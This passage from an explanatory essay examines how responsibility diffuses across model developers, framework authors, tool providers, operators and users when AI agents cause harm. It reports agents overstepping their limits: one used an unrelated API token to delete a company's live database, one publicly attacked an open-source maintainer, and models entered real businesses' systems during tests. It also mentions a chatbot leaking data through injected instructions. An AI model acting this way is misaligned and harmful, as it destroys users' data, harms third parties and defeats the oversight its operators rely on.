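# The problem of many hands in layered AI agent systems

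## The layers of an agent and the duties that arise when it fails

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model pursues a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, changing database entries or sending payments, while people check on it only occasionally. Most agents in use combine layers of software and services from several owners. When an agent does damage, every owner has contributed something and none has seen everything that happened. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this a "many-hands problem", a term from ethics for harm with so many contributors that no one is clearly accountable for it. Each owner may leave the failure to someone else, or several may react at once and get in each other's way.

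Five parties matter here. The *model developer* trains the model and supplies it, usually over the internet. The *framework author* writes the software, called the harness, that runs the model in a loop and passes on its requests. The *tool provider* runs the service on which the agent acts, for example a database host or a payment company. The *operator* is the business that configures the agent, gives it credentials and puts it to use, and the *user* is the person who sets it a task. Their layers of software and service together form the *agent stack*. One firm can hold several of these roles (a model developer that sells its own coding agent is also a framework author), but the roles remain distinct.

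### One tool call, there and back

A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format to have an outside program do something. Suppose an online shop for medical supplies keeps its customer records with a database host. Last week the staff entered forty made-up customers to test a new order form, and an employee now asks the shop's agent to clear out the test records.

The employee is the user. She sees her own request and what the screen shows in response. She can press a stop button, or refuse a step if the software asks for her approval, but she won't see the database command unless the software displays it.

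Her sentence is added to settings that the shop, as operator, set up earlier: standing instructions, a list of permitted tools and a credential that opens the database. Only the shop knows, for instance, that the same table holds both real and invented customers. It can limit what the credential allows, require approval for every deletion, or revoke access. But it probably made those choices weeks ago, and it may have nobody watching when the call goes out.

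The framework now packs the settings, the sentence and the tool descriptions into one text and sends it to the model. When the reply contains a tool call, the framework's code compares it with the operator's settings and then runs it, asks the user, or refuses. This code is the obvious place for a check because all the traffic passes through it. But if the shop runs its own copy of the software, the code's author sees none of the traffic and can only write checks beforehand and ship corrections afterwards.

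The model runs on the model developer's servers, where it turns the text into a command. The developer can train the model to ask before it deletes anything, screen the traffic for signs of trouble and suspend an account. But the developer receives only text, which covers only the part of the database that earlier tool calls have returned. Gardhouse and colleagues make the general point that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting.

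The database host is the last layer. It receives a valid command under a valid credential, without the employee's sentence and perhaps without any sign that an AI model wrote the command. The host can reject the command, cap the number of deletions, freeze the account or restore a backup. If it runs the command, it returns a short result ("40 records deleted"), the framework adds this to the running text, and the model writes a message to the employee. She therefore learns what happened only from a summary by the same model that issued the command.

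The European Union's AI Act divides the stack differently. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it puts obligations on providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and "deployers", who use a system under their own authority. Third-party tool providers fall outside these core roles, even though an agent's tools largely determine what it can do and what it can damage. The Act covers them mainly through contracts with the firms that build high-risk systems.

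### Five duties when the call goes wrong

In a variant of this case, the staff had typed the word "test" in the notes field of the invented customers, and the model writes a command that deletes every record with that word in its notes. The command matches the forty invented customers and also 2,300 real ones who once bought glucose test strips. The credential allows the deletion, the command is correctly formatted, and the employee did ask for a clean-up. The shop also runs a nightly program that cancels any order without a customer attached.

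When an agent fails, somebody has to detect the failure, stop the agent, bring its work to a safe stopping point, repair the damage and tell the people affected. The layers differ in which of these *fallback duties* they can perform.

| Fallback duty | What it requires in this case | Who is able to do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Notice that 2,340 deletions are too many for a tidy-up | The framework's author, through a built-in check on numbers; the host, from the unusual volume; the user, if the screen shows the count |
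| Stop | Halt the deletions still to come | The user, the operator or the host; the model developer only before the next call |
| Reach a safe stopping state | Hold the nightly program | The operator |
| Repair | Restore the records, make good the cancelled orders | The host has the backup; the operator knows which orders were real |
| Notify | Tell the customers | The operator has the addresses but may need the host's logs to know whom to write to |

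No layer can perform all five duties well. The host may be the first to notice something odd, but it does not know that a nightly program exists. The model developer can cut off the model at once, but a command already in the host's queue will still run.

An agent is in a *safe stopping state* when it has halted and waiting does no further harm. Pressing stop may not be enough to reach that state. If the employee presses it halfway through, the agent halts, but the shop is still due to cancel hundreds of orders in several hours. Repair can also be incomplete. The host can restore a deleted record, but nobody can undo the week a customer spent without supplies. The only remedy left is a *compensating action*, a new step that offsets the old one, such as an express delivery or a refund.

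Errors can be much harder to detect than in this example, where one number is enough to reveal the error. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The agent repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. Each of those sales would have looked normal to a payment company. Detecting the problem required comparing prices with costs over many transactions, and of the five layers only the operator would normally have both figures.

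### The fallback in driving automation

Some years earlier, engineers of self-driving cars wrote down an answer to the question of who takes over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document better known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. It also separates driving from the *fallback*, the response when something breaks or when the car leaves the conditions its maker designed the feature for. The fallback may be a person taking the wheel. Otherwise it ends in a *minimal risk condition*, "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

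At Level 3 the system does all the driving, and a human is responsible for the fallback. The car signals the person to intervene, keeps driving for at least several seconds, and relies on the person to respond. At Level 4 the system must perform the fallback and reach the minimal risk condition by itself. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, gives the example of a failure on a bridge without a shoulder. A Level 3 car may sometimes pull over by itself where there is room, but it remains at Level 3 because it cannot guarantee to do so everywhere.

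Two features of this scheme would be useful in an agent stack. First, the role is assigned before any failure, and a person who neglects it still holds it. Under J3016, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver, so the inattention is a lapse by a known person. Second, the scheme provides for the case where that person does nothing. If the human at Level 3 ignores the request to intervene, the vehicle may have a "failure mitigation strategy", separate from the driving system, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path.

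The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, has already adapted the levels to agents. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) makes the user or the user's organisation accountable for an agent that takes single steps on request. As the agent gains independence, accountability moves to the application developer, who builds the product around the model. At the top two levels, the developer shares it with the provider of the agent platform. CoSAI's table of levels lists the human's role and the agent's authority, but it omits the most useful part of the original, which specifies who performs the fallback and defines a minimal risk condition. Sharing accountability also fits poorly with the framework's own principle that each activity has exactly one accountable party.

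Part of the difficulty is that a car has a manufacturer that answers for the whole, while the medical-supplies shop's stack has nobody in that position. Under J3016, the manufacturer of a feature decides its level, operating conditions and proper use, and new international rules build on the same arrangement. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and that manufacturers will have to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. They must also run audited safety management over the system's full life cycle and keep monitoring its performance on the road (UN News, 2026). The rules are not yet in force, because the United Nations received the draft regulation on 28 July 2026 and a six-month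 period must pass before it counts as adopted (United Nations, 2026). The shop, by contrast, picked a model, a framework and a database host separately, and none of the three suppliers tested the combination.

A car can also usually brake, and a stopped car is usually safer than a moving one with a fault, but specialists disagree about what counts as a good stop. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that J3016 lets the minimal risk condition depend on what the driving system can manage at that moment. Suppose a car hits a deer, loses its sensors and halts in a live traffic lane because it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That may be the best stop attainable, but a sound system should have reached the shoulder, since the shoulder was there and the rest of the car still worked. If the definition accepts whatever state a system happens to reach,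 every system that stops at all succeeds, and the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 disappears. The Center proposes defining an *expected* condition alongside the *attainable* one. The expected condition would depend on the vehicle and the road, and would make no allowance for weaknesses in the driving system.

The same distinction applies fairly well to agents. A framework that ends its loop but leaves the nightly program running has reached the state attainable for that framework. The state one should expect also has the nightly program on hold. For a car, the expected state nearly always exists. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft UN guidance in which the vehicle is fully stopped with the parking brake on. An agent may have no comparable state unless somebody built one beforehand. Halfway through a deletion, for example, continuing destroys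 more records, reversing may overwrite orders that arrived in the meantime, and waiting leaves less time before the nightly cancellations.

### No layer acting, or too many

The shop's trouble can take two forms. In the first, nobody acts. The framework author assumed operators would restrict their credentials, the shop assumed the model would request confirmation before a large deletion, and the host assumed that anyone holding a credential intends what they send. Holding the nightly program was therefore an *unowned duty*, a fallback duty that no layer had accepted and nobody had assigned. CoSAI describes the usual aftermath using the example of a customer chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker slips it hidden instructions. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to its customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model. CoSAI warns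 that incident response stalls without named owners for detection, containment and remediation.

In the other form, *conflicting stop actions*, several layers act and interfere with each other, so the result is one that none of them intended or depends on who acted first. Suppose the shop starts to restore its records from the backup. The host's abuse filter detects another burst of changes from an account that has just deleted thousands of rows, and blocks it. Each step is sensible alone, but together they leave the table half restored. J3016 has a partial rule for such conflicts. A Level 3 system must give up control when its user asks for it, while a Level 4 system may delay, for example until it has steered the car out of a tightly spaced convoy.

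Fixing one of these faults can make the other worse. If every layer is told to step in whenever it detects a problem, fewer duties are left without an owner, but more interventions collide. Allowing only one layer to stop the agent prevents those collisions, but then nothing stops the agent if that layer isn't responding.

### Duty, accountability and liability

People often mean different things when they ask who is "responsible" for an agent. A *duty* is a job someone has before anything goes wrong, such as watching the deletion count or holding the nightly program. *Accountability* means having to explain afterwards, to someone entitled to ask, what one did and why. *Liability* means having to pay or bear some other legal consequence. The host might have had the duty to keep a working backup, the shop might owe its customers an explanation, and a contract might require a third company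 to pay.

Published schemes tend not to separate these duties. CoSAI uses "accountable" both for the party that should put a safeguard in place and for the party that answers when it fails. One of its examples is an airline that refused to honour what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian court held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay $812.02. The ruling settled liability for one wrong answer, but an order to pay does not by itself give anyone the job of catching the next one.

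The AI Act places duties on companies in advance and lets public authorities enforce them, but as Gardhouse and colleagues note, it gives citizens no right to sue under it. An injured person has to rely on other law. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that a system provider or deployer may have a formal duty to manage an agent's risks but lack the technical means to monitor or override what the agent does.

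This mismatch is already disputed in driving. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving, and that regulators should not underestimate the demands on people who must supervise such a system. The employee who asked for a clean-up and received only the word "done" had less information than a driver, who can see the road.

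## The many hands problem in ethics and computing

Governments faced the problem of many hands long before AI agents existed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejected the two usual answers to which official is morally responsible for a policy's outcome, and defended a third, in which individuals remain answerable.

### Thompson's case for personal responsibility

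The hierarchical answer, associated with the sociologist Max Weber, holds the person at the top of the chain of authority responsible. Thompson objects that governments rarely work as a single chain and that a minister has only loose control over her subordinates, so it is unfair to blame her for everything they do. Taking the blame is also often painless for her. A leader who announces that she takes full responsibility tends to cut the inquiry short, since everyone knows she did not personally commit the wrong. Much the same happens in companies. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* gives the example of Martin Winterkorn, who accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing when he resigned as head of Volkswagen after its emissions cheating came to light.

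The collective answer blames either every member of the organisation equally or only the organisation itself. It therefore treats an official who protested against a bad plan the same as one who pushed it through, although people ordinarily care about that difference. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts fining organisations and thinks it matters little in practice whether philosophers count them as moral agents. But he objects to penalising only the organisation, because individuals still have to carry out any reform, and a sanction that ignores who did what gives them little reason to behave better.

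On his own account, an official is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions were a cause of it, even if only one of many, and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He then spends most of the argument rebutting excuses.

A common excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". In a large organisation this is often true, because people are interchangeable. But each of those other people could use the same excuse, which would leave nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive can be responsible for a drilling crew skipping a procedure even if she didn't foresee that specific lapse, as long as she should have known such lapses were likely, for instance because the crew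 had strong incentives to hurry. And "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were unpleasant, like those of Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship.

The treatment of ignorance applies fairly directly to agents. A framework author who knows that models sometimes write deletion commands that match too much can foresee that kind of error, even though no author could have foreseen that a medical-supplies shop would have 2,300 real customers who once bought glucose test strips. The test requires only that the kind of error be foreseeable.

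Thompson concedes that personal responsibility has limits. After an oil spill or a banking crisis, the individual faults, even added together, can look small beside the damage. He proposes appointing overseers in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, they are clearly to blame for the next failure, even if many people contributed to it. The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which conflict because the best information tends to come from friends inside the organisation. Thompson still wants a proper inquiry into individuals' responsibility for past failures. He criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for drawing lessons without passing judgement on anyone, although one of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have destroyed the commission.

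His overseer also needs a government or company to give her authority, and nobody stands above the shop and its suppliers to appoint one.

### Four barriers in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem into computing in a 1996 essay. She expected that as software took over human tasks, there would be more harms for which no one took responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, illustrates all four, though the last less well.

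Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Earlier models relied on hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevent the beam from firing when something is out of place. In the Therac-25, AECL moved much of this protection into software. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative*, hospitals were told that an overdose was "virtually impossible".

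One person wrote the Therac-25's software and left little documentation, according to *Medical Radiation*, an entry in the systems-engineering reference work SEBoK. The many hands belonged to people outside the programming, whose decisions mattered as much. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists two software errors, a failed microswitch and reduced safety features among the contributing faults. The Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Socio-technical Analysis* includes machine operators, hospital physicists, salespeople, managers and government regulators among the people involved.

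Nissenbaum described many hands at four levels: a firm where nobody is in charge of every decision, teams that write separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may have contributed to the failure. The hardware level was decisive in the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner report that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error implicated in those deaths, but its interlocks limited the consequences. One can therefore blame the programmer for the error or AECL's designers for omitting the interlocks from the Therac-25, and both answers are correct but incomplete.

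Nissenbaum used "bugs" to mean the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is responsible. Leveson and Turner also consider errors inevitable ("there will always be another bug"), but they conclude that somebody must therefore make sure no single error can kill. Correcting each flaw as it turned up had not made the machine safe. The 1987 modifications included what Leveson and Turner describe as an independent safety mechanism, a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse.

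Blaming the computer has a similar effect, because people look less hard for a responsible person once they have found a machine at fault. Leveson and Turner criticize most earlier accounts of the accidents for blaming a software error and stopping there. AECL had begun with the opposite mistake, as its technical managers did not believe the machine could overdose anyone. After the first accident in Tyler, its engineers tested the machine for a day, failed to reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem. They reproduced it only after a second overdose there, with information from the hospital's physicist. Trusting the software too much and blaming it too much both drew attention away from the decision to remove the interlocks.

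Ownership without liability fits the Therac-25 case least well. Nissenbaum had in mind software companies that claim full property rights in a program and use the licence terms to disclaim liability for any harm it does. AECL sold a physical machine, and lawsuits followed. But ownership gave the company control over information. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software. The hospitals that used the machine found the problems and forced the company to respond.

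### What machine learning and agents add

Cooper and colleagues keep the four barriers and ask how they change when a program learns from data. Responsibility becomes harder to trace because many groups work on a learned model. One group defines the problem and gathers the data, another chooses the type of model, others train and compare versions, and yet another monitors the result in use. Many companies also start from a pre-trained model that a large technology firm released for general use. That model is already the product of many hands, and its maker may bear part of the blame for a bad application if it never specified what the model was suitable for. Even so, Cooper and colleagues treat tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address, not as a limit on what anyone could know.

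The barrier of "bugs" changes more. In 1996, calling an error inevitable was often a way to dodge blame. The claim is more plausible for a statistical model, because everyone expects it to be wrong some of the time. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that testing suggests will be 94 percent accurate. If it is, its developers can describe each missed cancer as an expected error. If accuracy later drops well below 94 percent, they can still call the decline a bug instead of admitting negligence.

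The paper also borrows from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who calls the party entitled to an explanation the "forum". The forum may be a court, a regulator, a journalist or the injured people, and it can pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. A complete scheme has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The medical-supplies shop example shows why "to whom" must be specified. The database host may owe the shop an explanation under their contract, but the customers whose records disappeared have no standing to ask the host for one.

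Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, find the word "barrier" too hopeful because it suggests something people can remove. They argue that in some arrangements of people, software and institutions, no one can take the answering role, so no effort within the arrangement can produce accountability. They call this *constitutive unaccountability*. They derived 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and wrote a diagnostic question for each.

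The framework divides the many hands problem into several of these conditions. It separates diffusion inside one organisation from diffusion along a supply chain, and adds "recursive diffusion", which includes agents starting further agents until the chain grows faster than anyone can trace it. Earlier accounts of the barriers do not include *nominal responsibility*, where the person formally responsible lacks the authority to intervene. Another condition, identified only in the interviews, is that people who build or operate AI systems may be unaware of the professional standards that apply to them.

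Nguyen and colleagues apply the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-looking identity across several websites, and for over a week nobody could identify its operator. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, which is the fourth barrier as Nissenbaum described it. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions.

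That count should be treated with caution because Nguyen and colleagues applied their own framework to a single system, OpenClaw, using three public sources. They describe OpenClaw as the most autonomous agent on public record. They claim impossibility only for holding the software itself accountable, because it cannot experience punishment or remorse. For such cases they suggest making people liable regardless of fault, or restricting where the system may run. On their scale, new rules, redesigned liability or better incentives would resolve most of the conditions, and a clear allocation of duties may be enough to deal with diffusion inside one organisation. An operator whom nobody can identify is a serious problem, but compulsory registration might well solve it.

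### How every condition can fail at once

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), define the problem more exactly as one in which a collective is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its individual members is. A member is blameworthy only if they are a moral agent, contributed causally to the outcome, knew or could have known what would happen, were free to act otherwise, and did something wrong. In the shop's stack, each of these conditions can fail for all five layers at once, which would excuse them all.

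| Condition | How every layer could fail it |
| --- | --- |
| Moral agency | Software did the work in each layer when the command ran, and a timer could have replaced even the employee's request |
| Causal contribution | Preventing the deletion took two safeguards, so no layer could have prevented it alone |
| Knowledge | The host did not know that the customers were real, the shop did not know how the model would search, the model developer had seen only part of the table, the framework author saw no traffic, and the employee saw only a summary |
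| Freedom | The employee could not change the credential, the shop's software offered only full access or none, the host's contract obliged it to run valid commands, the model developer could not recall a command already sent, and the framework author could not reach the shop's copy |
| Wrongdoing | Each layer kept to its own rules and contracts, and none of these required a limit on deletions |

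These excuses differ in strength. Lack of moral agency ultimately excuses nobody, because people had decided to let the software run unattended. Companies would probably offer lack of knowledge first, but this excuse fails, as it did for the oil executive, wherever ordinary care would have supplied the knowledge. Sharing more information would weaken it further, but not the other excuses. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly find that the obligations in the EU's AI Act that are built on disclosure by providers do not adequately deal with fragmented responsibility.

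Absence of wrongdoing is the hardest excuse to answer. If nobody had a duty to cap deletions before the accident, everyone involved can say afterwards that they breached none. The solution is to assign the duty beforehand. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for doing this well: the duty should be stated clearly, suit the context, be achievable with the party's abilities and support, and not conflict with the party's other duties. Telling the shop's employee to "supervise the agent" would fail at least the first and third criteria.

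The definition is hard to apply to an agent stack because it presupposes a collective that can be responsible, and the shop's suppliers have never agreed to do anything together. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random group of strangers can be responsible for failing to organise itself when the need for joint action is obvious. Her argument seems to apply even more strongly to companies that connect their products for profit, because they have had more time to organise than strangers in an emergency.

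### Measuring causal responsibility

If every layer can produce an excuse, it may look as though responsibility has drained away entirely. A calculation shows that causal responsibility, at least, has not. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed it in 2004. Take one party and ask how many other things would have had to be different before that party's conduct became decisive, meaning that the harm occurs if the party behaves as it did and does not occur if it behaves otherwise. If the smallest such number is k, the party's degree of responsibility is

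1/(k + 1).

A party that was already decisive has k = 0 and scores 1, while a party that no such change could have made decisive scores 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0. A voter becomes decisive only if five others switch sides, making the count 6 to 5, so k = 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

Now suppose that any one of the shop's five layers could have saved the real records on its own. The model developer could have trained the model to ask first, the framework author could have built in a check on numbers, the shop could have narrowed the credential, the host could have capped deletions, and the employee could have refused the step when she saw the count. None of them did. Changing only the host's conduct would have saved the records, so k = 0 and the host scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The other four layers each score 1 for the same reason. With fifty layers of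 this kind, each would still score 1, because the scores are not shares of a fixed total.

Suppose instead that no safeguard would have saved the records by itself, but any two together would have. If one other layer had acted, whether the records were lost would have depended on the host. That is one change, so k = 1 and the host scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, as does every other layer. Sometimes only one particular pair can help. For example, a count on the screen is useful only if the framework author displays it and the employee reads it. If nothing else could have prevented the loss, those two score 1/2 each and the remaining three score 0.

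The calculation confirms that nobody can escape causal responsibility merely by blaming the others. When two layers had to act together to prevent the harm, asking whether it would have happened without one party's failure clears every layer, since it would have happened anyway. The formula still gives each of them a causal responsibility of one half. Porter and colleagues recommend a test that leads to the same qualitative conclusion, in which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both methods depend on judgement about which alternatives were open. For example, a cap on deletions counts as a missed chance only if the host could reasonably have imposed one on paying customers.

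Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is a party's average responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of their rifles holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

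When any layer could have prevented the loss alone, the host's responsibility is 1. If the host believed that 1 in 1,000 bulk deletions under a valid credential is a mistake that will go through unless it steps in, its blame under this definition is 1/1,000. If the other layers had equally good reasons to expect no trouble, all five are fully responsible in the causal sense but almost blameless. The definition can also use what a party ought to have believed. If the host could have learned from its own logs that 1 in 20 such deletions by agents was a mistake, and it had a duty to read the logs, its blame rises to 1/20. In these cases every layer is a cause of the loss, but knowledge, control or an assigned duty may be missing.

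### Whether AI opens a new gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a different problem, which he called a *responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know and control what it does. A machine that learns in use comes to follow rules that its maker did not write and cannot predict. Matthias concluded that neither the maker nor the operator can then justly be held responsible, and that the machine cannot be either. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

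Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, replies that this gap reduces to older problems, whichever view we take of what an AI system is. He defends the same position in a journal article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025). If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, he argues, the problem is one of responsible collectives, such as a company or a team. If it is a moral agent without responsibility, or not a moral agent at all, the problem is that of many hands. He grants that AI adds new things to answer for, notably large databases and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are unusually numerous and widespread.

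The best reply is to imagine the same agent made and run by a single programmer, who gathers the data, trains the model, writes the harness, runs the database and gives the agent its task. She has nobody to share the blame with, yet she may be no better than Matthias's manufacturer at predicting what the agent will do. If a gap remains in her case, it cannot be a many hands problem. A defender of the reduction could answer that such a programmer hardly exists, because she too would start from other people's data and tools. Most real systems are built that way, but this doesn't show that unpredictability and the division of labour are the same difficulty.

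The example of the lone programmer supports Matthias's argument less than it first appears to. She cannot predict the particular deletion, but she knows that she is releasing something unpredictable, and she can be held responsible for releasing it without a cap or a backup. Her negligence accounts for every harm except the kinds that no careful person would have anticipated. Some philosophers go further and hold that the responsibility gap is incoherent or of little importance.

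For agents in use today, unpredictability and the division of work among companies are best treated as separate problems because they need different remedies. Unpredictability limits what even a single owner can know, so the sensible response is to restrict the damage an agent can do. Dividing the work among companies reduces knowledge further and removes much of the control, but contracts and rules can restore some of what is lost.

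### Blame on the nearest human

When responsibility is unclear, blame may fall on the person who happened to be closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

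One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when the sensors failed.

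The shop's employee is in a similar position. Her name is on the request, and the shop can show that she had a stop button. But she did not choose the model or the credential, and she never saw the command. A confirmation box could make things worse for her. If it reads "Delete matching records?" without giving the number of records, her click adds almost no protection but records her approval of the deletion. Nguyen and colleagues offer a useful check for nominal responsibility, asking whether the person formally responsible actually has the authority to intervene.

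In the OpenClaw case, by contrast, people could see the agent but not the human behind it. The maintainer it attacked estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, so he received some of the blame himself.

Degree of responsibility does not help the employee's defence. In the case where any layer could have saved the records alone, she scored 1, the same as each of the four companies. The formula does not account for the host having months to set a cap while the employee had a few seconds to read a dialogue box.

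## Two incidents in which every layer could point to another

In April 2026 a small company, PocketOS, lost its live database in much the same way as the medical-supplies shop lost its customer records. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its database host, Railway, each published an account, so readers can compare explanations of the same failure from two layers of one stack. Between July and September, four AI companies disclosed that their models had entered the systems of real businesses during security tests. The AI companies had hired a contractor, Irregular, to provide the test environment.

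### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS was using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool whose agent can edit files and run commands. Anthropic was the model developer, Cursor was the framework author, Railway was the tool provider, and PocketOS was both operator and user.

The AI Incident Database and Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day, both date the deletion to Friday 24 April. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage disk on which a Railway customer keeps a database. Deleting it required an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to send commands to Railway. The agent found one in a file unrelated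 to its task and sent a single deletion command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups disappeared from view along with the data. Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X, and Cooper replied that such a deletion should not have been possible. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. His newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The agent had stopped on Friday, but PocketOS was far from a safe stopping state, because more people whose booking records were lost kept arriving every hour.

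More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Cooper stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post dated 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery. The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remained, but Tom's Hardware describes the data as apparently restored in full, which is also Railway's position. The gap was probably in the old backup that Crane used over the weekend.

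### The founder's account and Railway's

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree on what command the agent sent but disagree about why it could do so much damage.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that Railway never warned him that the same token could delete storage, and that nobody can restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, by contrast, writes that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can cover a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the creation screen did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

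Crane therefore seems wrong about environments. He may be right about operations, since none of these tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, can allow someone to change a domain without also allowing them to delete a disk. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token limited to that project might have been enough to delete the live database.

The accounts agree that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing an account, had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab says the agent used a legacy endpoint, meaning an older entry point, and explains that automated build scripts had long relied on the API to run any command with a valid token. But Railway already knew that agents were starting to use its platform. Crane notes that the company had promoted a service for connecting them the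 day before the deletion.

Crane had good reason to fear that the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab answers that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. This is reassuring about the data, but Railway's response is still a concern because it had the means of repair for two days while its customer did not know they existed.

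Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups. This is the most valuable change to come out of the incident because it works whatever the model's reason for sending the command. It still depends on someone noticing the deletion within 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, but an archive that nobody opens for a month would be lost. Abdelwahab goes too far when he writes that the fixed set of tools in Railway's agent service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

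Cursor's part is harder to assess because Crane doesn't explain which of its guardrails were switched on. He quotes Cursor documentation that advertises guardrails able to stop commands that could destroy a live system, and he says that PocketOS had also written safety rules for the project. He concludes that instructions to a model are generally "advisory, not enforcing", so the real limits have to be built into tokens and the services that receive the commands. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. Neither Tom's Hardware nor The Deep Dive had seen a public statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Many users on X blamed PocketOS itself, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

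The assumptions in the table below are inferences from what each company did. Those for Anthropic and Cursor are the least certain because neither company explained its actions.

| Layer | What it could have done | What it seems to have assumed | What it said afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (model developer) | Train the model to ask before it deletes anything it did not create | The harness and the credential would limit the damage | Nothing in public that Tom's Hardware or The Deep Dive had seen |
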